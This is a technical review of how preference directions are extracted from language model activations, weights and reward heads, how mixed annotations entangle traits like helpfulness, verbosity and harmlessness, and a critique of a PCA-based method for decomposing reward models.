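# Extracting, separating and combining preference directions in language models

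## Preferences as directions inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it on a large amount of text, then on people's judgements of its answers, to make it more helpful, for example, or less likely to assist with harm. In recent years researchers have found a way to change such traits with less computation. They compute a preference direction, which is a vector (a list of numbers) that represents one preference, and add it to the numbers the model computes with. If every preference had its own direction, a user or group could choose a mixture of preferences without anyone having to train a new model. The difficulty is changing one preference without changing the others.

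Mixtures of preferences matter because people who ask the same question can care about different things. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of whether to invest in nuclear energy to combat climate change. An economist wants construction costs weighed against the pace of decarbonisation. An environmental justice advocate wants to know which communities will live beside the plants, and an ethicist concerned with later generations wants the answer to focus on the waste. These readers may agree on all the facts, but an answer written for their average gives each of them only a little of what they wanted.

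Averaging does worse where people want opposite things. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give an example in which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another. Always giving the majority's choice disappoints 49% of people every time, while picking at random in proportion to the votes disappoints everyone about half the time. Only a model that adapts its choice to each person can satisfy them all. They also show that where everyone has the same preferences, such a model gains nothing and may need more training examples to do equally well.

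### Pluralistic alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions and values. Pluralistic alignment accounts for differences in those values between people. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that training towards an average preference treats variation between people as noise. They define three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton-pluralistic model sets out all reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model faithfully adopts whichever perspective or value someone specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

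Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate three forms of pluralism with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Overton pluralism requires an answer that presents the defensible positions side by side: broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and no change. Steerable pluralism requires an answer that coherently follows a given condition, such as putting access for people with limited mobility first. Distributional pluralism requires the model's answers to divide in the same shares as the population's views in a survey, for example 50% for broad expansion, 30% for exemptions and 20% for no change. Success at one form does not guarantee success at another. In a case Wu and Bodhwani construct, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size favour an option. A model that swaps the two groups' levels of support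 still matches the population as a whole perfectly, but misrepresents both groups.

This section covers the steerable form, which is tested by how faithfully the output follows the condition. A change in the output is not enough, since a model can respond to a group's name with a stereotype of that group. Researchers disagree about whether the form also covers single users. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as steering towards one user's values, whereas Wu and Bodhwani treat it as an adjacent field, because predicting one person's choices does not show that a system represents a population's disagreements. That is a fair limit on what a personalisation result can prove, but the method is the same in both cases. It starts from a preference profile, supplied by a person or a group, which is a list w with one number for the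 emphasis on each preference. Pan and colleagues give the example w = (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0), which is hard to express as a written instruction.

### Learning a preference from comparisons

Most of the data come as preference pairs, in which an annotator has marked one response to a prompt x as preferred (y⁺) and another as rejected (y⁻). Comparisons are easy to collect but carry little information. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* that a single user often supplies only 5 to 15 usable pairs, and that a pair does not show why the user chose one response over the other. The user may have preferred its content or just its formatting.

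The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical tool that also serves to rank sports teams, turns such choices into scores. Each response has a score r, its reward, and the rewards fix the probability of each choice. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

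Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The probability that one response is preferred over the other depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one reward is higher by one point, that response has a 73% chance, and if it is higher by three, 95%. A reward model is a network trained to produce these rewards. Its training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), a penalty that grows as the model assigns a lower probability to the annotator's choice. If the pairs come from many people and the data don't record who made each choice, the fitted reward describes their average preferences.

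Developers long used the reward model as an intermediate step. They trained the language model by reinforcement learning to write responses with high rewards, and a penalty of strength β kept it close to a reference model, usually its own starting point. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model, which they called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Write π(y|x) for the probability that the trained model gives to response y, and π_ref(y|x) for the reference model's probability. The best possible solution to the reinforcement-learning problem satisfies

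π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The awkward term Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. What remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry penalty:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

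The reward of a response now measures how much training has raised its probability, and the loss falls as the preferred response's reward rises relative to the rejected one's. At the start of training, the model and its reference copy are identical, so the two responses have an equal implied chance of being preferred. With β = 1, doubling the probability of the preferred response and halving that of the rejected one gives implied odds of four to one for the preferred response. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have the largest effect on its weights.

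### Where a direction can live

**Activations.** As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, the activation h. To extract a direction from activations, one runs contrasting texts through the model, records h at the same layer for each, and averages the differences:

v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, did this with multiple-choice questions. Both texts in a pair contained the same question and differed only in the answer letter at the end, so that whatever they shared cancelled out. Earlier work had used a single pair; averaging over hundreds reduces the noise. Pan and colleagues draw their contrast from the prompt instead, and compare the activations under a persona that holds some value with those under a neutral prompt. Either way, the result becomes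 a steering vector when one adds it during generation:

h′ = h + αv

The strength α sets how hard to push, and a negative α pushes the other way.

Im and Li (2025) prove in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that no other single vector comes closer than the plain average, in mean squared error, to moving each negative activation onto its positive partner. On seven multiple-choice tests with a small Llama chat model, the average also beat vectors from classifiers and from principal component analysis, which finds the axis of greatest variation. But steering with the average adds the same vector whatever the model was about to write. On the refusal questions that the model already got right, steering lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 34 percentage points.

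Activation directions take the least compute to obtain. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU) for each vector, because the method runs the model without training it. Changing α changes the mixture from the next response onward. However, the quality of the text declined at large strengths.

**Weights.** The weights θ are the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model is in use. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtract a model's original weights from its weights after fine-tuning, that is, after further training on some task. The difference is a task vector:

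τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original, and then θ_new = θ + λτ

Setting λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ moves the model away from the behavior learned in fine-tuning. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model's weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss of fluency.

Obtaining a weight direction requires training models. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) derive each direction from two models trained with DPO, one towards a preference and one against it. Training the four models needed for helpfulness and harmlessness took four hours on eight high-end GPUs. After that, making a new mixture only requires addition, which takes seconds, and the edited model takes no more compute to run than the original.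 However, one set of weights holds only one mixture at a time, so users with different profiles need different copies.

**A reward model's final layer.** A reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer on top, which turns a list of features φ(x, y) into a single score. That layer is itself a vector, the reward head:

r(x, y) = v · φ(x, y)

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) infer from the Bradley-Terry model that a preference is a direction in feature space. The probability of choosing y⁺ over y⁻ is σ(v · (φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻))), so a pair agrees with the preference when the difference between the two responses' features points the same way as v. Papers often write the head v as w, but this report uses w for the preference profile. The feature space has 2,048 dimensions for Gemma-2B, a small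 open model, and 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Learning good features takes a full round of training on many people's comparisons, but fitting a new person afterwards takes little data. Barreto and colleagues freeze the features and fit only the person's own weights on them by standard logistic regression. About 30 comparisons were enough in a test with simulated users, each defined by a list of likes and dislikes over 13 measurable properties of a text. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, fitted one direction for the whole population and an adjustment for each user on two large datasets of real people's choices, and found that the adjustments did not reliably improve prediction. A reward head cannot generate text by itself, but it can be used to pick the best of several candidate responses or as the target for training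 a language model.

### Angles, projections and the weighted sum

Whether two directions interfere depends partly on the angle between them, which a two-dimensional example can show. Let a = (1, 0) represent emphasis on economics and b = (0.6, 0.8) emphasis on fairness. Both have length 1. Their dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries, is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, or orthogonal, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Here it is 0.6, so the angle is about 53 degrees.

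The dot product of a vector with a direction of length 1 is the vector's projection, or how far it extends along that direction. A full step along the fairness direction b is therefore also a step of 0.6 along the economics direction a. The two directions are entangled, because increasing fairness also increases economics. If b were (0, 1), its projection on a would be zero.

All the methods aim at the same object, a sum of K preference directions weighted by the profile:

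w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_K v_K

Methods add this sum to the model's activations or weights, or use it as a single reward head. They all use the requested emphases directly as strengths, assuming that each strength controls only its own preference.

The assumption fails in the example. A user who wants more economics and less fairness, w = (1, −1), receives a − b = (0.4, −0.8). Its projection is 0.4 on a and −0.4 on b, so most of the request has cancelled out. A user who wants more of both, w = (1, 1), gets a projection of 1.6 on each. With more than two directions, the same calculation uses the Gram matrix, which is the table of all their dot products. The inverse of this matrix gives one way to correct for the overlap.

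Some directions are nearly orthogonal without any correction. Ilharco and colleagues found this for most of their task vectors from image classifiers. The largest exceptions were between similar tasks, such as reading digits from two different collections. This is only mildly encouraging for preference directions, because helpfulness and harmlessness are both judgements about the same conversations and may well have more in common than recognising traffic signs and recognising satellite photographs do.

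Preference directions in activations or weights can interfere with each other even when they are orthogonal. A reward head is linear, so the rewards from several heads add up exactly. But changes to activations or weights pass through later nonlinear layers, so moving along one direction can change the text in ways that the cosine between directions doesn't predict. Detecting these side effects requires measuring the preferences that weren't meant to change.

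## How mixed annotations put several preferences into one direction

Researchers compute a preference direction from the differences between preferred and rejected responses, so the direction includes every trait on which the two regularly differ. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two responses to a question about what mitochondria do in a cell. One correctly answers energy production in a single sentence, and the other is longer and wrong. A reward model scored them 1.23 and −0.92, which under the Bradley-Terry model means a 90% chance that a person prefers the short one. Correctness and brevity could each explain that preference, and we can't tell from the scores how much either contributed. A direction computed from many such pairs would push a model towards both correctness and brevity.

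### One overall label or several

Some datasets contain only one choice for each pair of responses. Anthropic's HH-RLHF has about 160,000 annotated samples in two halves. According to *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026), crowdworkers produced the helpfulness half by holding open-ended conversations with models and choosing the more helpful response. For the harmlessness half, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful one. The halves therefore differ in their conversations as well as in the trait judged. The less harmful reply to a dangerous request may well be a refusal, which is also less helpful, but the data contain no helpfulness label for that pair.

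An overall label can also mix preferences by design. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected overall choices on more than 40,000 pairs and asked annotators to justify each choice in a sentence or two. Of these justifications, 49.4% contain a word about correctness (such as "accurate"), 49.5% a word about coherence and 31.2% a word about verbosity (such as "concise" or "longer"). The count misses reasons that annotators put in other words, and a mention of length doesn't show whether the annotator preferred the longer or shorter response. Still, 31.2% is high given that, under the guidelines, verbosity should normally affect the ranking only when two responses were otherwise tied. Verbosity words are more common in the justifications for code (38.0%), so a vector from coding pairs would probably mix the preferences differently.

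Other datasets have separate labels for each attribute. According to *CoPL* (2025), GPT-4 rated each response in UltraFeedback for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. In HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, people rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. PKU-SafeRLHF has 83,400 entries, each with one preference for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, according to *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (2025). With separate labels, researchers can measure how often two preferences coincide, but the responses may still differ in several ways at once.

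### A toy model of mixing

A toy model shows how large the effect can be. Let h be the difference in activations that greater helpfulness makes, and b the difference that greater length makes. (Here h no longer stands for the activation itself.) Assume that the two are orthogonal and have length 1, and that every preferred response differs from the rejected one by h, plus b if it is longer or minus b if it is shorter. If 80% of the more helpful responses are also longer, the average difference is

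h + 0.8b − 0.2b = h + 0.6b

The vector's cosine with the length direction b is 0.6/√(1 + 0.6²), or about 0.51. Adding the vector to make responses more helpful therefore also makes them longer. More pairs of the same kind won't remove the length component, since they only make the estimate of the 0.6 more precise.

Two preferences that people do want can mix in the same way. Let s be the difference that greater harmlessness makes, again orthogonal to h and of length 1. Let r be the correlation between the two labels, which for a choice between two responses is the share of pairs on which the labels agree minus the share on which they disagree. Extraction from each set of labels gives

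v_helpful = h + r s and v_harmless = s + r h

and the cosine between these vectors is 2r/(1 + r²). At r = 0.3, which means that the labels agree on 65% of pairs, the cosine is 0.55, although h and s are orthogonal. It is nearly twice the correlation because each vector contains part of the other.

The choice of which pairs to keep can move r to −1 or 1. A version of UltraFeedback called UF-P-2 has two groups of simulated users, and each group cares about a different attribute. *CoPL* reports that the dataset's creators removed every pair on which the groups agree, to concentrate on controversial cases. That leaves r = −1, and the toy model's two vectors become h − s and s − h. These point in opposite directions, so no combination of them gives more of both attributes. *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* kept only harmless data from PKU-SafeRLHF on which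 the two objectives agree, which makes r = 1 and the two vectors identical.

The toy model describes a plain average. Directions that come from preference training have a further problem, which *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) explains for a simplified model whose log-probabilities are linear in a response's features. An unwanted feature can enter the direction through its mean, as length does above, but it can also enter through "leakage". Suppose preferred and rejected responses have the same average length, but preferred responses are longer when they are much better and shorter when they are only slightly better. Length then correlates with the size of the quality difference, and training can put weight on it. Both effects depend only on the distribution the pairs come from, so a larger sample from that distribution removes neither.

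### How strongly attributes correlate

*HelpSteer* (2023) reported that helpfulness correlated strongly with correctness and coherence, and weakly with complexity and verbosity. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected new ratings for *HelpSteer2* and compared the two datasets.

| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
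| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In the toy model, the drop in the correlation for verbosity would lower the cosine from 0.48 to 0.12. This is only an illustration, since the correlations are between ratings of single responses, not between differences within pairs. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker correlation with coherence to better models, whose responses were almost all coherent and so hardly differed in coherence. But HelpSteer also had business prompts, responses from one model and one annotator per response, while HelpSteer2 had mostly chat prompts, responses from several models and at least three annotators per response. The comparison shows that such correlations can change between datasets, but it doesn't isolate the cause.

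*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the helpfulness and harmlessness labels favour different responses in 53.83% of pairs in BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions. Two unrelated labels would disagree on half of all pairs, so 53.83% corresponds to r = −0.08 and a toy-model cosine of only −0.15, which is too weak to support the paper's claim of strong conflict. In HelpSteer, at least two of three attributes disagreed on 11.86% of pairs. Three unrelated labels would do so on 75%, so the HelpSteer attributes are closely correlated.

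To test the consequence, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on one preference and then evaluated it on another. They measured accuracy as the share of held-out pairs on which training moved the model towards the preferred response, so 50% means it moved towards that response as often as away from it.

| Dataset | Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
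|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 41.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 38.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 73.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 51.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 51.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 45.3% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | Honesty | 84.3% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction following | 85.8% |

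Training for helpfulness reduced harmlessness on HH-RLHF and increased it on PKU-SafeRLHF. The model and training settings were the same, so the difference must come from the prompts, the responses or how annotators judged them. A fixed relation between helpfulness and harmlessness inside the model can't explain it.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, the effect is almost entirely one-way. The toy model produces this if s is much longer than h, and harmlessness was a much stronger signal than helpfulness in training, with an average reward margin of 14.1 against 0.6. On UltraFeedback, instruction following and honesty hardly separate. Training on instruction following raised accuracy on honesty to 84.3%, while training on honesty itself reached 82.4%.

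### Vectors that point to a topic or an answer label

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced a confound. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether steering can bring a given concept into a model's answers, and grouped the example instructions into five topics. One set of examples kept the natural mix of topics, while another set of the same size took about 90% of its examples from a single topic. They computed steering vectors from each set by grand-mean centring, which subtracts the average activation over all concepts from the average activation for the target concept. A second model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance and fluency, and the score was the harmonic mean of these ratings.

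Grand-mean centring scored 0.565 with the natural mix and 0.306 with the skewed set. The skewed vectors had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so about 72% of their squared length lay along it. When the researchers used their knowledge of the topics to remove that direction, the score rose to 0.583.

Their own method needs no topic labels. For each concept, it finds a small set of directions along which that concept's activations vary widely while those of the other concepts vary little, then projects the steering vector onto them. The projected vectors scored 0.543 on the skewed data and had a cosine of only 0.071 with the topic. This is good evidence that skewed examples alone can ruin a vector, and that much of the damage is reversible. But the method treats whatever the target shares with the other concepts as contamination, which is right for topics but could delete part of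 what people meant when they connect two preferences.

A vector can also pass its own benchmark while representing the wrong thing. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, examined a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had to judge whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model answered "entailment" every time, so it missed all 4,957 contradictions. They computed a steering vector from the difference between successful and failed cases. Successes were almost all entailments and failures almost all contradictions, so the vector mostly captured the difference between the two answer labels.

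The vector raised accuracy to 100% when applied only to the types of question that the model had failed. When Yuan and Vlachos applied it to 500 questions of types that the model had already mastered, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" 298 times. Further controls support their diagnosis. On three other reasoning tests, adding a constant to the score of the answer label gave the same accuracies as the vector. Steering only the final answer token reproduced the whole gain, while steering only the written reasoning before it produced none. A vector computed from shuffled success and failure labels also flipped the answers. However, their results at lower strengths are inconsistent. They write that no strength restored the contradictions without damaging the entailments, but their table shows perfect accuracy at strengths between 0.25 and 1. The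 evidence against the vector is therefore clear only at the strength they chose, 1.5.

Preference data can cause similar errors. In multiple-choice pairs like those of Panickssery and colleagues, the texts differ in the answer letter, so the answer that shows the trait has to be A as often as B to keep the letter out of the direction. A harmlessness vector may do little more than raise the probability of the words that begin a refusal. Testing it on harmless questions that the model already answers well would reveal this.

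### What a cosine can prove

If confounds can produce a cosine of 0.55 between orthogonal traits, a measured cosine is weak evidence about the traits themselves. There is a more basic difficulty. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove that a vector's effect on a model's output need not determine the vector. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the logits (the model's scores for each possible next token) with respect to the activation. For a small strength α,

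change in logits ≈ αJv

If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, because J(v + v₀) = Jv. The same is true for any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors that point in different directions have the same effect as v.

The proof assumes that the network is differentiable almost everywhere, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out different degrees of the trait, and that steering has some effect. It also requires the rank of J to be lower than the number of activation dimensions. The other assumptions don't guarantee this, since a vocabulary has many more tokens than an activation has dimensions. Venkatesh and Kurapath support the low rank by counting the dimensions along which activations vary, and find about 60 out of 4,096 in a Llama model. But they used only 200 prompts, whose activations can't vary along more than 199 dimensions. The count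 also measures where activations usually lie, which doesn't establish which directions have no effect on the later layers. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a truly invisible v₀ would have to satisfy the condition for every prompt.

In their experiments, adding a random direction orthogonal to the steering vector barely changed a classifier's score for the trait. Vectors from two extraction methods, the average difference and the first principal component, also scored alike although their cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but two vectors that both had little effect would score alike as well. Yet an orthogonal vector as long as the steering vector changed the logits 54% to 105% as much as the steering vector did. The sounder conclusion is that a test of one trait can't tell such vectors apart, even where they change the output differently. This matters more than the theorem for combining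 preferences, because the untested part of the change could affect another preference.

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the cosine between two steering vectors can change even when the network's outputs don't. If a layer's activations are multiplied by an invertible matrix A, and the next layer's weights by the inverse of A, the network computes the same function. But each steering vector v becomes Av, which can change the angles between vectors. In the toy model, a suitable A makes h + 0.6b and b orthogonal, so their cosine drops from 0.51 to 0. The derivation uses a plain layer, whereas most language models also rescale each activation by its overall size. A general A would disturb this rescaling, so real models allow fewer choices of A. Even so, a cosine depends on the model's coordinates and the extraction method as well as on the traits.

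Orthogonal directions can still interfere. Bhandari and colleagues trained each model on a second preference after the first and compared the two update directions. The average cosines were between −0.007 and 0.028 in all eight runs, yet the second round of training lowered accuracy on the first preference by as much as 10.7 percentage points. Cosines are still useful for comparing vectors from the same model and method.

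### Remedies in the data

The cleanest way to keep other traits out of a direction is to write matched pairs, which differ in one trait only. Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, found that an age direction from descriptions such as "young woman" and "old man" changed people's gender as well as their age in generated pictures. Descriptions of a "young person" and an "old person" gave a cleaner edit, but the researchers also averaged over only the words for age, which may have contributed. Matching requires someone to name the unwanted trait in advance, and a preference such as fairness is harder to isolate in a pair of long answers than age is in a caption.

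If writing new pairs is impractical, one can balance the contrasts by reweighting the existing pairs. In the toy model, giving the 20% of pairs with a shorter preferred response the same total weight as the other 80% cancels b exactly and leaves h. This makes the estimate noisier, because 100 pairs then carry about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones. Balancing fails if a combination never occurs in the data. Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing and counterfactual examples for their label problem but test neither. Their Llama model gave no correct answers on contradictions, so there were none to give more weight to.

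Moya and colleagues add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the unwanted feature, and let each response win half the time. Training on a tie pushes the model towards giving both responses the same reward, and has no effect if it already does. Choosing the ties with the largest reward gaps reduced the feature's influence about as much as choosing at random, but required fewer ties. This method suits directions that come from training, such as preference vectors and reward heads. It doesn't correct an average of activation differences, because balanced ties contribute zero on average and so shrink h + 0.6b without changing its direction.

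Balancing two preferences requires separate labels, but these are not enough on their own, since the labels can still be highly correlated, as they are for correctness and helpfulness (0.94). Datasets about individual taste also have this problem. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) found little correlation between its users' choices and the five HelpSteer2 attributes, but on its easy questions, which often compare a personalised response with a general one, verbosity alone predicted the choice with high accuracy.

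**Removing examples.** Dropping every pair in which the preferred response shows both traits overcorrects. In the toy model, it leaves only the pairs with a shorter preferred response, and the vector becomes h − b. Dropping the pairs on which two labels conflict makes it harder to adjust the balance between the two preferences. Li and colleagues varied the share of such pairs from 0% to 90%, trained one model per preference and averaged the models' weights. With fewer conflicts, the mixtures scored better on both preferences, but changing the emphasis made less difference. At 90%, they were hardly better than the model before preference training. The toy model predicts both results. Without conflicts, the two vectors are the same, so changing the emphasis has no effect. At 90%, r is −0.8, and an equal mixture of h − 0.8s and s − 0.8h is only 0.1h + 0.1s.

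### Links in the sample and links in people's judgements

Some traits may be linked in the judgements themselves, but all these remedies treat the link as an accident of the sample. The HelpSteer3 guidelines from Wang and colleagues define helpfulness as overall quality, including correctness and coherence. Orthogonalising the helpfulness vector against correctness would therefore overcorrect, because the result would no longer represent what the annotators judged. Warmth and sycophancy, whose training examples overlap, are a harder case because some people may consider a little flattery part of being warm.

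Between HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, helpfulness became almost uncorrelated with verbosity and more correlated with correctness, which suggests that the link with verbosity came mostly from the sample or the rating procedure. Researchers could test where such a link comes from by writing four responses to each prompt, one for each combination of two traits (helpful and long, helpful and short, and so on), and having different people rate each trait, so that one rater's general impression doesn't affect both scores. If the longer response still gets higher helpfulness ratings when its content is the same, the link comes from people's judgements. If the difference disappears, it came from the sample, and balancing the data is the right correction. Some combinations may be almost impossible to write, such as an answer that is thoroughly wrong and still helpful. That would be evidence that the two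 preferences are not separate.

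## Splitting pooled comparisons into several reward directions

Averaging over pairs that carry only an overall label gives one mixed direction, but individual pairs vary around that average. One pair may differ mainly in humour and another mainly in safety, so this variation might contain several preferences that nobody labelled. Luo and colleagues try to recover these preferences with Decomposed Reward Models, a method that uses principal component analysis (PCA).

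### How Decomposed Reward Models work

The method starts with a fixed language model or reward model and takes the difference in features for every preference pair:

z = φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻)

PCA finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the perpendicular direction that covers the most remaining variation, and so on. Each component v can serve as a reward head, so Gemma-2B's 2,048 features yield 2,048 reward heads without any training.

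PCA does not determine the sign of a component. If a component v separates jokes from serious answers, v might reward the jokes or penalise them. Luo and colleagues therefore keep both v and −v. In their experiments, they used 50 components and their negatives, for a total of 100 heads.

A new user then supplies a few comparisons to set the mixture. For each head j, let L_j be the average of −log σ(v_j · z) over the user's pairs, which is low when the head agrees with the user's choices. The weights are a softmax of the losses:

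k_j = exp(−L_j) / Σᵢ exp(−Lᵢ)

The user's reward head is the sum of all the heads, each multiplied by its weight. These weights are rather even, since a head with zero loss gets only twice the weight of a head that gives both responses in every pair the same score. The mixture works because the heads come in opposite pairs, v and −v. If s is the average of v · z over the user's response pairs, then v gets eˢ times the weight of −v. When s is zero, the two heads cancel and the component has no influence.

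So when the margins are small, the adapted head is close to the user's own average difference, restricted to the 50 components. PCA chooses those components so that a handful of comparisons doesn't have to determine all 2,048 numbers.

### The argument for principal components

Luo and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for using PCA. They centre the differences so that their average is zero, and consider a reward head v that maximises

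J(v) = average of log σ(v · z) − λ‖v‖²

with λ > 0. This is Bradley-Terry training with a penalty on the length of v. At the maximum the gradient is zero:

average of (1 − σ(v · z)) z − 2λv = 0

For small u, they approximate 1 − σ(u) as 1/2 + cu, where c is an unspecified constant. The 1/2 term disappears because the differences average to zero. This leaves Sv = (2λ/c)v, where S is the covariance matrix (the average of zzᵀ). So v is an eigenvector of S, and the eigenvectors of S are the principal components.

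The constant has a definite value, however. The slope of σ at zero is 1/4, so 1 − σ(u) ≈ 1/2 − u/4 and c = −1/4. The equation becomes

Sv = −8λv

A covariance matrix S has no negative eigenvalues, because v · Sv is the average of (v · z)², which can't be negative. So when λ is negative, the only solution to Sv = λv is v = 0.

This conclusion doesn't depend on the approximation. The function log σ is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average of log σ(v · z) is at most log σ(v · average z), which on centred data is log σ(0) = −log 2. The zero vector reaches this bound, and the penalty makes every other vector worse. No linear head therefore fits centred preference data better than predicting 50% for every pair. Forcing v to have length 1, as the paper does at first, doesn't restore the link to PCA. To second order, log σ(u) ≈ −log 2 + u/2 − u²/8, so on centred data with small margins the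 best unit vector is the one with the least variance, which is the last principal component.

The centring is what removes the preference. If m is the average difference before centring, the same approximation gives

v ≈ 2(S + 8λI)⁻¹m

where I is the identity matrix. Under a strong penalty, v points along m, the consensus direction. This direction predicts well by itself. Eldagla and colleagues found that the average difference chose the preferred response in 59.1% of held-out pairs on one dataset and 63.8% on another, while the trained head of the reward model that supplied the features reached 59.0% and 63.6%. Luo and colleagues ran PCA with the default settings of the software library scikit-learn, which subtract the mean.

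PCA also makes very little use of people's choices. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a pair turns z into −z but leaves zzᵀ unchanged, so before centring, S is the same whatever the labels are. After centring it becomes S − mmᵀ, so the labels matter only through m, the consensus that PCA subtracts. If m is small compared with the scatter, shuffling the labels would give nearly the same components. The components describe how the responses in the dataset differ, and experiments must test whether those differences help to predict preferences.

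### What the components predicted

Luo and colleagues ran PCA on 550,000 pairs from datasets including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. They took features from two reward models, built on Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, and from an instruction-tuned language model, Gemma-2-9B. They tested on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and on five categories of Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), a test in which the better response depends on a stated criterion.

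One baseline was a single head trained on the same 550,000 pairs. Another used 100 random heads, weighted by the same softmax as the components. The table gives accuracy on RPR with the Gemma-2B features. The last two columns show accuracy after adaptation to five pairs from the category.

| RPR category | Single head | Best of 100 components | Random heads, adapted | Components, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
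| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 71.3% | 78.9% |
| Narrative | 66.2% | 82.5% | 78.2% | 87.1% |
| Linguistic creativity | 81.7% | 88.5% | 92.0% | 95.3% |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1% | 88.1% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Humour | 69.0% | 96.4% | 90.7% | 97.5% |

The third column makes the method look better than it is, because Luo and colleagues picked the best head for each category after scoring all 100 on it. Some categories have little more than 80 pairs, and with so few, the best of 100 heads guessing at random would score about 64%. Chance can't explain the 96.4% on humour, so at least one head does separate funny answers from others. But the 27-point gap over the single head overstates the improvement, because it compares a selected head with an unselected one.

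Adaptation is a fairer test because five pairs set the weights, so nobody has to choose the best head. Across the RPR categories, accuracy rose from 71.4% for the single head to 90.0%, but random heads reached 84.8%, which is 72% of that gain. Random heads probably do well because weighting them by their fit also moves the sum towards the average difference across the five pairs. The comparison omits the obvious baseline of using that average directly.

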